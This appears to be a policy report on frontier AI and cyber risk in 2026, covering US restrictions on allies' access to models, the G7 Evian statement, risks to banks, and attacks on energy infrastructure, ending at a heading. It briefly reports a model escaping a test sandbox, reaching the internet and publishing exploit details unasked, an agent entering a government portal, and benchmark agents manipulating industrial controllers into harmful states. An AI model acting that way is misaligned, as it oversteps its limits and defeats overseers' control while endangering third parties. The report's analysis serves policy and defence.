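The United States has a trusted partner programme for companies. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, developers can voluntarily offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as highly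 sought after among US companies, although they did not know how the administration chose members.

In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its reviews. The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, which is hard to justify on security grounds because nobody can recall such models after release. The exemption makes more sense if officials believed American open-weight models were too far behind the frontier to matter much.

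Allies have had to negotiate access one at a time, and for the European Union this has been slow. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that at the start of June Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. The US order followed, and when Commerce lifted it, the EU was still asking for Mythos and using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, instead. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only about three months after the original offer, and Techzine reported that the agency did not get the newer version 5.1.

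Britain had much better access, but it was not secure. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show new models to the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. Britain, which signs intelligence warnings with the United States, had therefore lost and regained its early access within about three weeks.

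Security professionals can also apply directly to Anthropic for access under its October rules. This route may be more useful to a foreign bank than anything the G7 discussed, but Anthropic cannot promise that the US government will not interfere with it.

### Wide access or narrow access

The US case for restriction is that each new user gives attackers another way to reach the model, such as a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Suppose that each partner organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. With 50 partners, roughly the number Project Glasswing started with, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 39% (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). With 200, roughly the number after its expansion in June, it is 87%. The 1% is invented, and Anthropic can cut off accounts it catches being misused, so a breach of this kind would do far less harm than the theft of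 the weights. Still, the calculation shows why officials concerned about security might resist even reasonable requests for access.

Before the order, the White House had opposed a plan to extend Mythos access to 70 companies, citing both security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. More foreign users presumably leave less computing power for American ones.

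Nationality is a poor measure of the risk. A well-run French bank is probably a safer user than a careless American one, yet the order excluded the French bank because it was foreign. A rule based on how well an organisation protects its accounts would have addressed the danger more directly.

European leaders argued that their weakness would endanger the United States too. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch, as quoted in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Germany's central bank warned that European governments needed to request Mythos to protect their financial institutions, while several American banks were already getting access, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

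Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies, so they could scan their systems for vulnerabilities. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such tools help defenders only if access is reliable and uninterrupted. A grid operator that builds its security checks around a model and then loses access may be worse off than one that kept its old methods, at least until its staff can restore them.

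Many American specialists agreed with the allies. Two days after the order, more than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Google and Adobe, wrote to the administration to complain that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Most of their companies presumably used the models or hoped to, but the complaint is consistent with the Five Eyes agencies' advice a week later.

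Allies lose less from lacking access to Mythos when the software at risk is widely used. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in Linux, the patch also protects a hospital in Lyon, provided the hospital installs it. Allies lose much more when only one organisation has the code or settings, as with a bank's in-house payment system or the configuration of a power company's control network, because no American partner is going to search those for flaws.

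Allies also have to trust the Americans to report the flaws they find. The National Security Agency is among the US agencies that have tested Mythos for both cyber defence and digital espionage, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). An agency that spies abroad sometimes has reason to keep a flaw secret so it can exploit it. There is no evidence that this has happened with a flaw Mythos found, but a European government would be unwise to rely on such an agency alone for warnings.

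Restricting a model can only delay attackers from getting a comparable one. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated in July, ENISA's three-month wait used up between two-fifths and three-quarters of defenders' expected head start. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, attackers have been able to download a model comparable to one that the US government kept from its allies in June. The delay helped if defenders spent it fixing their software, but foreign defenders could not use Mythos 5 for this while they waited for access. On this evidence, the case for giving vetted allies early access is stronger than the case for making them wait, even allowing for some leaks.

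### National models and the countries left outside

Better access would not remove the dependence Carney objected to, because the United States could still withdraw that access. This is the main argument for technological sovereignty, a country's ability to run essential technology without another government's permission. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, saw the presence of an AI company from every G7 member at the lunch as a sign that none of them wanted to depend on the United States. He expected them to pursue cooperation and sovereignty at the same time.

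The European Commission has announced plans for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres under European control, and has proposed laws to strengthen the region's cloud, AI and chip industries. Critics say Europe remains years behind. Trump also criticised the Europeans for lagging, saying in an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that they were "losing their way entrepreneurially".

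A national model that is years behind Mythos would be a poor substitute, because it would miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. It would also probably run on American-designed chips, which the US government can restrict too, so the country would still depend on the United States. There is a stronger case for keeping a good open-weight model on a country's own computers as a backup. Nobody could switch it off, and it would be months rather than years behind the frontier. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some governments will not want to use them to protect critical systems such as power grids.

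Allied governments seem to be settling for a mixture of cooperation with the US and independence from it. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that they would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to those suppliers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the EU has behaved much as Bhadelia describes. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI components, while insisting that its laws were not negotiable.

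Countries outside the G7 have less to bargain with. The G7 Research Group (2026) lists the leaders of Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates among the participants at the Evian summit, but their invitations did not include a promise of access. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, asked that trusted and strategic partners be part of the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was asking for a place among those partners, and his argument would not help a poorer country with no data centres or investment to offer.

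On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026). Such an organisation could share patches and warnings fairly safely, but not a model like Mythos 5, because its members would include the governments that the Americans and their allies most fear as attackers. Poorer countries could still get a good deal of protection if the companies and agencies that have such models searched those countries' software for flaws and published the fixes promptly. That would require money and staff, but Washington would not have to trust every government with the model.

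## The G7 statement at Evian: frontier AI beside energy and economic security

On 17 June 2026, the day they had lunch with the heads of AI companies, the G7 leaders agreed a statement on the world economy. It begins with energy, because a conflict in the Middle East had disrupted trade through the Strait of Hormuz. Three sentences on frontier AI come later. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the statement.

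AI and energy probably appear together in the statement because finance officials, who did much of the preparation, saw both as current threats to the economy. The leaders did not write that AI might help someone attack an energy system.

### From the Strait of Hormuz to quantum computers

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) starts with the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage off Iran that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The leaders wanted ships to pass freely, "without any form of charges", and asked all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". They then called for more diverse supply chains and larger oil reserves.

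The leaders turned next to economic security. They were worried about "non-market policies and practices", such as state subsidies that lead factories to produce far more than customers want. G7 governments mostly use this phrase about China, though the leaders did not name a country. They also promised to look for "vulnerabilities" in strategic sectors, meaning dependence on too few suppliers rather than flaws in software.

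The statement discusses frontier AI and quantum technology in the same paragraph, after a short one on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the development banks. Quantum technology concerns finance officials because quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects payments. The rest, about half the statement, deals with trade and savings imbalances and does not mention AI.

Some of the statement's earlier language would also fit the dispute over Anthropic's models. Five days before the leaders condemned arbitrary export restrictions, the US government had stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The leaders also wanted to reduce "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies, the same concern Carney raised about American AI. But the United States had agreed to the text and presumably did not mean to criticise its own order. The leaders left the trusted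 partners scheme out of the statement.

### Three requests about AI

The leaders first asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies. The request also covered productivity and jobs, so the ministers could meet much of it without discussing hacking.

Second, the leaders asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". Finally, they encouraged cybersecurity agencies and other institutions in existing G7 groups to talk more.

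They named no attacker, and the word "attack" does not appear in the statement. The only possible victim they mentioned was the financial sector.

The request to the expert group was hardly new. The G7 (2026) finance ministers and central bank governors had used almost the same words in their communiqué of 19 May to describe work the group was already doing. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that day that the ministers and governors had agreed on this work because of models such as Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). Katayama also said that the finance meetings play a central role in shaping the leaders' text. The leaders mainly added a place for technology companies in the discussions and the encouragement to cybersecurity agencies.

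The statement originated in the finance ministries, which helps explain why it addresses AI alongside oil. The Financial Stability Board, a watchdog that the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, similarly discussed energy and commodity markets and then frontier AI models at its June meeting (FSB, 2026).

The leaders may have made a stronger promise elsewhere. Bitter wrote that they unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. Those words are not in the growth statement, and Bitter did not name the document they came from. They could belong to another Evian text, perhaps one about online platforms, since "algorithmic systems" is a common term in that field. Without the original document, the quotation is poor evidence that the G7 agreed to test frontier models for hacking ability.

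Bitter also found that digital commitments were a smaller share of the total at Evian than at the 2025 Kananaskis summit, where they reached 47%. Bitter attributed the drop partly to the large number of commitments on other subjects, and thought the substance of the digital commitments made up for it. On AI cyber risk, the growth statement gives little support to that view.

### The cyber expert group and the work since June

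The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) advises finance ministers and central bank governors on the security of the financial system. Its members come from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. It has no responsibility for power grids or hospitals, and it cannot give orders to banks.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group publishes advice and runs exercises. In September 2025 it issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity that, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), was meant to raise awareness "rather than set guidance or regulatory expectations". The group attached a similar disclaimer to its January 2026 roadmap for quantum-resistant encryption (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026).

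The exercises are more practical. In 2024, according to the Banque de France, 23 financial authorities and some private companies rehearsed their response to a large attack on all G7 countries at once. The group finished another exercise on 18 May 2026 and has adopted a plan to hold them more often. The Bank of Canada (2026) announced this in July, a month after the Evian summit, but the exercise ended before the summit and was not a result of it.

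The national cybersecurity agencies' own body, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), is probably one of the "existing G7 groups" the leaders had in mind. In May, before the summit, it published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of an AI system's parts. If someone finds a flaw in one of the parts, a company with such a list can quickly see whether it is affected. These specifications are more concrete than anything the leaders asked for.

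Since June, the finance officials have mostly made plans. In early July, Katayama said that the G7 would discuss criteria for which flaws financial institutions should fix first, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). Such criteria would be useful if AI models find more flaws than a bank can fix. Katayama suggested starting with areas such as preventing deposit outflows and money laundering. The G7 does not appear to have published any criteria yet.

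The ministers met again in Bangkok in mid-October. Katayama said afterwards that they would hold joint exercises on AI-driven attacks, according to a Reuters story cited in Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The French presidency's communiqué was vaguer. The passage quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* reports only that the ministers discussed the risk and ways to strengthen "collective preparedness".

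These would be tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined attack without touching real systems. They had no date as of 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reports that the organisers are considering whether to invite private banks. The organisers probably should invite them, since banks and their suppliers run most of the systems that would fail.

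By late October, the FSB had finished a related list of 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The practices are voluntary and not specific to frontier models, although some would help with those too, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*.

### Ninety days of oil, and no number for AI

In the energy passage of the Evian statement, the G7 leaders encouraged all oil-importing countries to build reserves in line with the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 90-day requirement. The IEA, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis, requires its members to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports.

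A country with net imports of one million barrels a day would need a reserve of 90 million barrels. If a blockade cut off a third of its imports, the reserve could replace the lost oil for 270 days. The leaders also warned against "pro-cyclical effects", presumably because prices would rise further if every country filled its tanks during a shortage.

| Subject | Who should act | What they should do | Measurable goal | Deadline |
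|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil reserves | Oil-importing countries | Build adequate reserves | 90 days of net imports | None |
| AI and the economy | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Discuss opportunities and risks | None | None |
| AI and cybersecurity | G7 cyber expert group | Share information and identify best practices | None | None |
| AI and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity agencies and other institutions | Talk to each other more | None | None |
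| Quantum technology | G7 governments | Keep helping the financial system prepare | None | None |

The oil goal is weaker than it looks because it only encourages countries to act and sets no deadline. It is also aimed mainly at countries outside the G7, since all seven members already belong to the IEA. Still, anyone with the figures can check whether a country has 90 days of oil, while it is much harder to judge whether ministers have discussed AI enough.

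Oil is also easier to measure than security, and governments have had fifty years to agree on how to do it. But finance already has some usable measures. Under international principles from 2012, payment and settlement systems should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. The G7 could have set a similar goal for large banks, such as being able to rebuild their main systems within two days if an attacker wiped them.

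A patching target would be riskier than a recovery target. A bank that has to install every urgent patch within a week might skip testing them, and the FSB warned in June that rushed patching could add to the problems. Banks can practise recovery on spare computers without changing the systems their customers use, so a recovery target seems a better place to start.

### How a software flaw could become a financial crisis

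Banks have been attacked for decades without the financial system collapsing. The argument that AI could change this begins with shared software. Competing banks often use the same operating systems, open-source programs and payment networks, so a flaw in one of these products exposes every bank that uses it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned that AI will help attackers find and use the same weaknesses faster and against many more targets. They are less concerned about new kinds of attack.

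Banks also rely on a small number of suppliers, especially for cloud computing. On 20 October 2026, a failure at Google Cloud in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, along with services at several other institutions. The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, given the following week, used the case to illustrate the danger of shared suppliers. The disruption was linked to a technical failure, but an attacker who got into such a supplier might cause similar disruption deliberately.

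Shared suppliers make it much more likely that many banks fail at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week. If the outages are independent, three or more banks will be down in the same week about once in 170 years. If every outage comes from one supplier that all ten use, all ten will be down together about once every two years. The average number of outages is the same in both cases, but customers cannot switch to another bank when all ten are down.

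AI also leaves less time to prevent this. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, expects the time available for patching to shrink from weeks to hours. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) points out that regulators require banks to test changes before making them. Attackers inside a network now need an average of only 29 minutes to move to other computers, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike that Adrian and colleagues cite.

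In the last step, customers lose confidence. If several banks stop making payments, customers of other banks may wonder whether theirs is next and move their money, which they can now do on a phone in seconds. A bank that needs cash quickly may have to sell bonds at low prices, which lowers the value of the same bonds at other banks. IMF staff described this chain in a May article that the business group EACCNY reposted.

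Central banks can stop an ordinary run by lending to a sound bank until people calm down. A cyber attack could be harder to handle if it damages the records of who owns what, since a loan does not restore lost data. This is why Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wants firms to be able to recover from "bare metal", or computers with nothing installed. ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes this from Bailey's August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors.

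The evidence is much better for the first steps than for the last. Outages at shared suppliers happen regularly. Adrian and colleagues also mention technical failures in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in 2025, which affected core financial markets. But neither started a bank run, and no cyber attack is known to have caused a financial crisis. The ESRB described three scenarios, ranging from a local incident to disruption of the whole system, and explicitly did not estimate how likely they are.

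Concentration also has advantages that tend to be underrated in these warnings. A large cloud company can afford better security staff than a small bank, and it can fix a flaw for thousands of customers at once. Banks also configure the same software differently, so an exploit that works at one may fail at another. Sharing suppliers probably reduces the number of small incidents but raises the risk of a very large one.

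Several institutions now agree that frontier AI raises cyber risk in finance. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, calls the models a "game changer", though it also describes significant opportunities for defenders. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent, because work from the ESRB and the IMF draws on the same Anthropic reports and AISI tests for what the models can do. Financial authorities add useful knowledge of how banks depend on one another. A widespread outage caused by an attack on shared technology seems plausible enough to prepare for, but the idea that such an outage would lead to a financial crisis is still mostly theoretical.

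### What the economic approach gains and hides

Treating AI cyber risk as an economic problem brings it to officials with legal powers. Financial supervisors can inspect a bank, order it to fix a weakness and often fine it if it doesn't. Sweden's regulator, for example, has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves, according to Colliander. Finance ministers also control budgets, though the leaders promised no money for cyber defence in the statement.

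Governments have good reason to use these powers. A bank pays the full cost of its security, but other banks and their customers get part of the benefit, so the bank will probably spend less than would be best for everyone. Adrian and colleagues consider public intervention necessary partly for this reason. Small banks may need help as well as pressure, because much of the cost of security is the same for a bank of any size.

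The economic approach may also have made it easier to agree on a text. In February, the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. In June, the United States accepted a text that gave work on frontier AI to finance officials, who already met regularly and could not regulate American developers. Giving them this work probably also made the text less useful.

The approach is limited because financial authorities are responsible for only part of what AI-assisted attackers might damage. IMF staff had pointed out in May that finance shares digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services, so an attack could spread from one sector to another. The leaders could have given this as a reason to discuss AI and energy together, but they did not.

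The leaders also left out hostile states and military use. The ESRB notes that NATO and many governments regard cyberspace as a domain of warfare, and that a country could use access to frontier models to pressure others. A supervisor can make a bank harder to break into but cannot deter a foreign intelligence service. The G7's digital ministers had been more direct on 29 May, when they recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyber activities and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The leaders could have repeated that sentence, as they did the finance ministers' sentence.

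The statement also omits loss of control, although there was already public evidence of it. During a security test before its April announcement, Mythos escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and published details of its exploit on public websites without being told to. Adrian and colleagues describe the episode in their June paper. Two days after the Evian statement, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, which better information sharing between central banks would not have prevented.

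By the end of August, Bailey had written to the G20 asking governments to support the safe release of AI models "as a priority", according to the FSB's summary. He also warned that many countries lack protocols for developing and releasing frontier models, Wealth Professional reported in *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, noted that the letter followed several incidents in which models targeted outside systems during tests.

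Bailey was right to include the developers, since banks cannot defend against every new model by patching their software. But he was writing to finance ministers and central bank governors, who seldom have power over AI companies. When the US government wanted to stop Anthropic's models in June, it used the Commerce Department's export controls.

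## Attacks on power grids and pipelines: how cyber risk becomes energy risk

Hackers attacked energy supplies long before the G7 leaders addressed oil and frontier AI in the same statement. They blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015, led an American company to close its main fuel pipeline in 2021, and stopped a turbine at a Polish heat and power plant in December 2025. It is less clear how much AI adds to the risk, because most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

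### From an office computer to a turbine

An attacker who wants to stop a turbine usually has to reach a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs one machine or part of one. Many times a second, the PLC reads sensors, runs its program and sends commands to valves, pumps or switches. Staff supervise PLCs from control-room screens.

Few companies keep these controllers completely separate from their office computers, so an attacker in the office network looks for a computer that can reach both the network and the controllers, such as the server that engineers connect through. If a stolen password works on it, the attacker may be able to open the same screens the operators use.

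Some attacks don't go through the office network at all. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, traces the attack on the Polish turbine back to a wind farm. The attacker got through the wind farm's firewall and took over a mobile router, which gave access to a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Devices on that network could contact each other freely, which let the attacker find a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route, but found that many Polish companies had set up such networks in the same way.

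Sabotage is harder than theft. A thief only has to copy the data once, but a saboteur has to find which of the controller's many stored values matters, change it, and keep it changed while the controller and the operators try to correct it. If an attacker switches on a pump to overfill a tank, the controller may detect the high level a moment later and switch the pump off.

Stopping a machine is easier than damaging it. In Poland, the attacker put the plant's controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. Such a shutdown usually lasts only until staff can restart the machine, whereas replacing a wrecked turbine might take months.

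### Ukraine, Colonial Pipeline and Poland

| Attack | What stopped | Effect on customers | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | Electricity from three regional companies | About 225,000 lost power for several hours | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Fuel deliveries, for five days | Many filling stations in the south-eastern US ran out | None |
| Poland, 29 December 2025 | A steam turbine, and remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms | Nobody lost heat or power | Probably wrote part of a program used against a manufacturer |

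The attack on Ukraine was the first publicly acknowledged cyber attack to cause a power cut. The intruders had started at least six months earlier, according to George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016). They sent phishing e-mails to office staff, stole passwords and used them to enter the control networks. At about 3:35 p.m. on the day of the attack, they began opening circuit breakers with the operators' own software. They disconnected 30 substations at one company, Kyivoblenergo, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing warnings.

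The attackers also disabled the equipment that staff needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. E-ISAC recommended judging a power cut by its size and duration. By that standard this outage was modest, since a bad storm can leave more people without power for days. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

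Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide entered its office network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, then locked computers and demanded a ransom. There is no evidence that the group reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial closed the pipeline because it feared the malware would spread to them. During the closure, worried drivers filled their tanks, which made the fuel shortage worse. Colonial paid about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

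The Colonial case shows that a criminal who knows nothing about pipelines can interrupt a country's fuel supply just by making the operator doubt that its systems are safe to run. It is the most relevant of the three cases for AI because AI agents have been tested much more thoroughly, and have so far had more success, against office networks than against industrial equipment.

The attackers in Poland had wider access but achieved less. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how they wrecked controllers at the wind and solar farms, where many of the controllers still had factory passwords. The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies could no longer control them remotely. At a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, the attackers tried to wipe the company's computers. Security software stopped the wiping program after it had started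 on more than 100 machines.

The turbine, at a smaller plant serving about 50,000 residents, stopped at around 7 a.m. in cold, snowy weather. Operators began restoring the controllers from backups about half an hour later, while the attacker was still in the network. Plant staff at first assumed that a maintenance contractor had made a mistake, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks that day. Companies elsewhere may also have mistaken sabotage for ordinary faults and not investigated.

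Investigators disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska linked the servers and routers used in the attacks to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

Nobody has shown that AI was decisive in any of these attacks. In 2015 and early 2021, no language model could have helped an intruder much. In Poland, the attackers also hit a manufacturing company on the same day, and CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the part of the program that overwrote the company's files. The code seems to have been meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file would have been.

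### What AI has done against industrial equipment

In January 2026, an intruder at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to explore the office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude found a server connecting the office to industrial equipment. The intruder was looking for data to steal and did not know about the connection, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). When told to attack the server, Claude tried lists of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the intruder saw anything beyond the server.

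On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a more deliberate effort, in which attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. "This is not a theoretical risk," they wrote, as quoted in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026). But the agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, which is preparation for an attack. They did not identify the attackers.

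Laboratory tests give a better idea of what AI can do once it reaches a controller. Mythos had already completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, in some of its attempts. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) went further by using real controllers from four manufacturers, connected to simulated tanks and heaters. Each AI agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overfilling a tank. The agent had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change. It had an hour and up to 100 actions, and succeeded only if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

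| Stage the agent reached | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from it | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for 38 of the 75 successes, in 48 runs. The other four models succeeded between 5 and 15 times each. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the best result today would probably be higher.

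Most of the failures had one of two causes. In 98 runs, the agent never read anything from the controller, and nearly all of these runs involved two of the four controller makes. In another 62, the agent changed a relevant value but could not hold the harmful state, because the controller kept correcting the process or the task required several conditions at once. Agents that could change a relevant value overfilled a single tank in 25 of 34 runs, but succeeded in only 11 of 33 runs with four connected tanks.

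The test left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The agents started with a connection to the controller, which the attackers in Ukraine took months to get. No operators were watching, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether an agent could damage real equipment. Still, the results are strong evidence that today's models can manipulate a physical process to some extent.

Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, using information about the targets. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Some of them may have refused, but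 outsiders cannot check because Frenos did not name the models. Frenos also sells security products. Nobody carried out the plans, and carrying out an attack is harder than planning one.

### Equipment, safety devices and knowledge of the site

Attackers used to need specialists for each make of controller, and often a controller of their own to practise on. AI is weakening this barrier. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, AI agents changed a relevant value in 57% of runs on four makes of real controller, and in all 60 runs when a software controller using one common protocol replaced them. The security company Forescout set out to use AI to adapt an exploit for one controller to a similar model, though it started with a working exploit from its own earlier research.

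Physical safety devices are a stronger barrier. A mechanical relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, regardless of any computer command. Many plants also have separate safety controllers that shut down the process. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the controllers shut the plant down and the intrusion was discovered.

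Protection that runs on the ordinary controller is less dependable. In one PLCBench task, the harmful range for the tank's level began at 85%, but the protection did not start lowering the level until 90%, so an agent could do harm without triggering it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators protect the whole dangerous range and keep the safety systems out of reach of anyone who can write to the controller.

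An attacker's knowledge of the plant may matter most. Help Net Security contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, someone who understood refrigeration opened the right valves, flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never written the function meant to do the damage.

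A language model can already provide a good deal of general information about refrigeration. It would lack details such as the valve numbers at a particular plant, but it could extract these from stolen documents. The attackers in Poland searched e-mails and files for information about industrial control systems, and a model could read thousands of such pages in the time a person needs for a few. Live readings also help. In PLCBench, agents that could see more of the process turned a relevant change into sustained harm 64% of the time, compared with 44% for agents that could see less.

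An attacker can also disrupt a plant by accident, without understanding how it works. Sabin notes that some industrial equipment fails when it receives unexpected messages, so even an unsuccessful attack can interrupt a service. The same could happen if an AI agent got into a control network while looking for data, as OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. There is no known case of this at an energy company.

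### Data centres as a load on the grid

AI also affects energy security because it uses a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do not run AI.

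For a grid operator, the concentration of data centres in a region matters more than their total electricity use worldwide. Nearly half of US data centre capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA, and the largest sites under construction will each use as much electricity as two million households. If new data centres take up a region's spare generating capacity, an attack on a power station there would be more likely to cause a blackout.

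Large loads can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their backup supplies at almost the same moment. The grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, and operators had to bring the voltage down. The incident was accidental, but it suggests that an attacker might try to trigger a similar disconnection deliberately.

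*Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning that hackers could black out a grid by hijacking cloud accounts, since AI training can cause spikes in electricity use. Threatening a whole grid would take an enormous amount of computing. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserves to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. If an AI chip and its cooling use about one kilowatt, an attacker would have to start or stop roughly three million chips at once to cause a swing that large. Few cloud customers, if any, control that many. A smaller swing might still cause problems in a region with many data centres and weak power lines, so the danger seems more local than the warning implies.

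### When fuel is already short

An attack on a pipeline does more harm when fuel is already short. Suppose a region uses 100,000 barrels of fuel a day, gets half of it through one pipeline and has a million barrels in storage. If an attack closes the pipeline, the region draws 50,000 barrels a day from storage, which lasts 20 days. If drivers panic and buy twice as much, it draws 150,000 barrels a day and runs out in just under seven days. That is still enough to outlast a five-day closure like Colonial's. But if an earlier shortage had halved the stocks, they would last only a little over three days.

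CERT Polska reported that, under the conditions at the time, the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 wind and solar farms had stopped generating. The same loss might have destabilized a grid with several gas plants idle for lack of fuel.

A conflict can also cause both energy shortages and attacks on energy systems. The Strait of Hormuz normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day, according to the IEA, and a conflict that closes it gives the states involved a reason to attack their enemies' energy systems. Help Net Security reports that a group US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been interfering with controllers in American energy and water facilities since at least March 2026. The group needed neither an exploit nor AI because anyone could reach the controllers over the internet, and it connected to them with the manufacturers' software.

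### Which links the evidence supports

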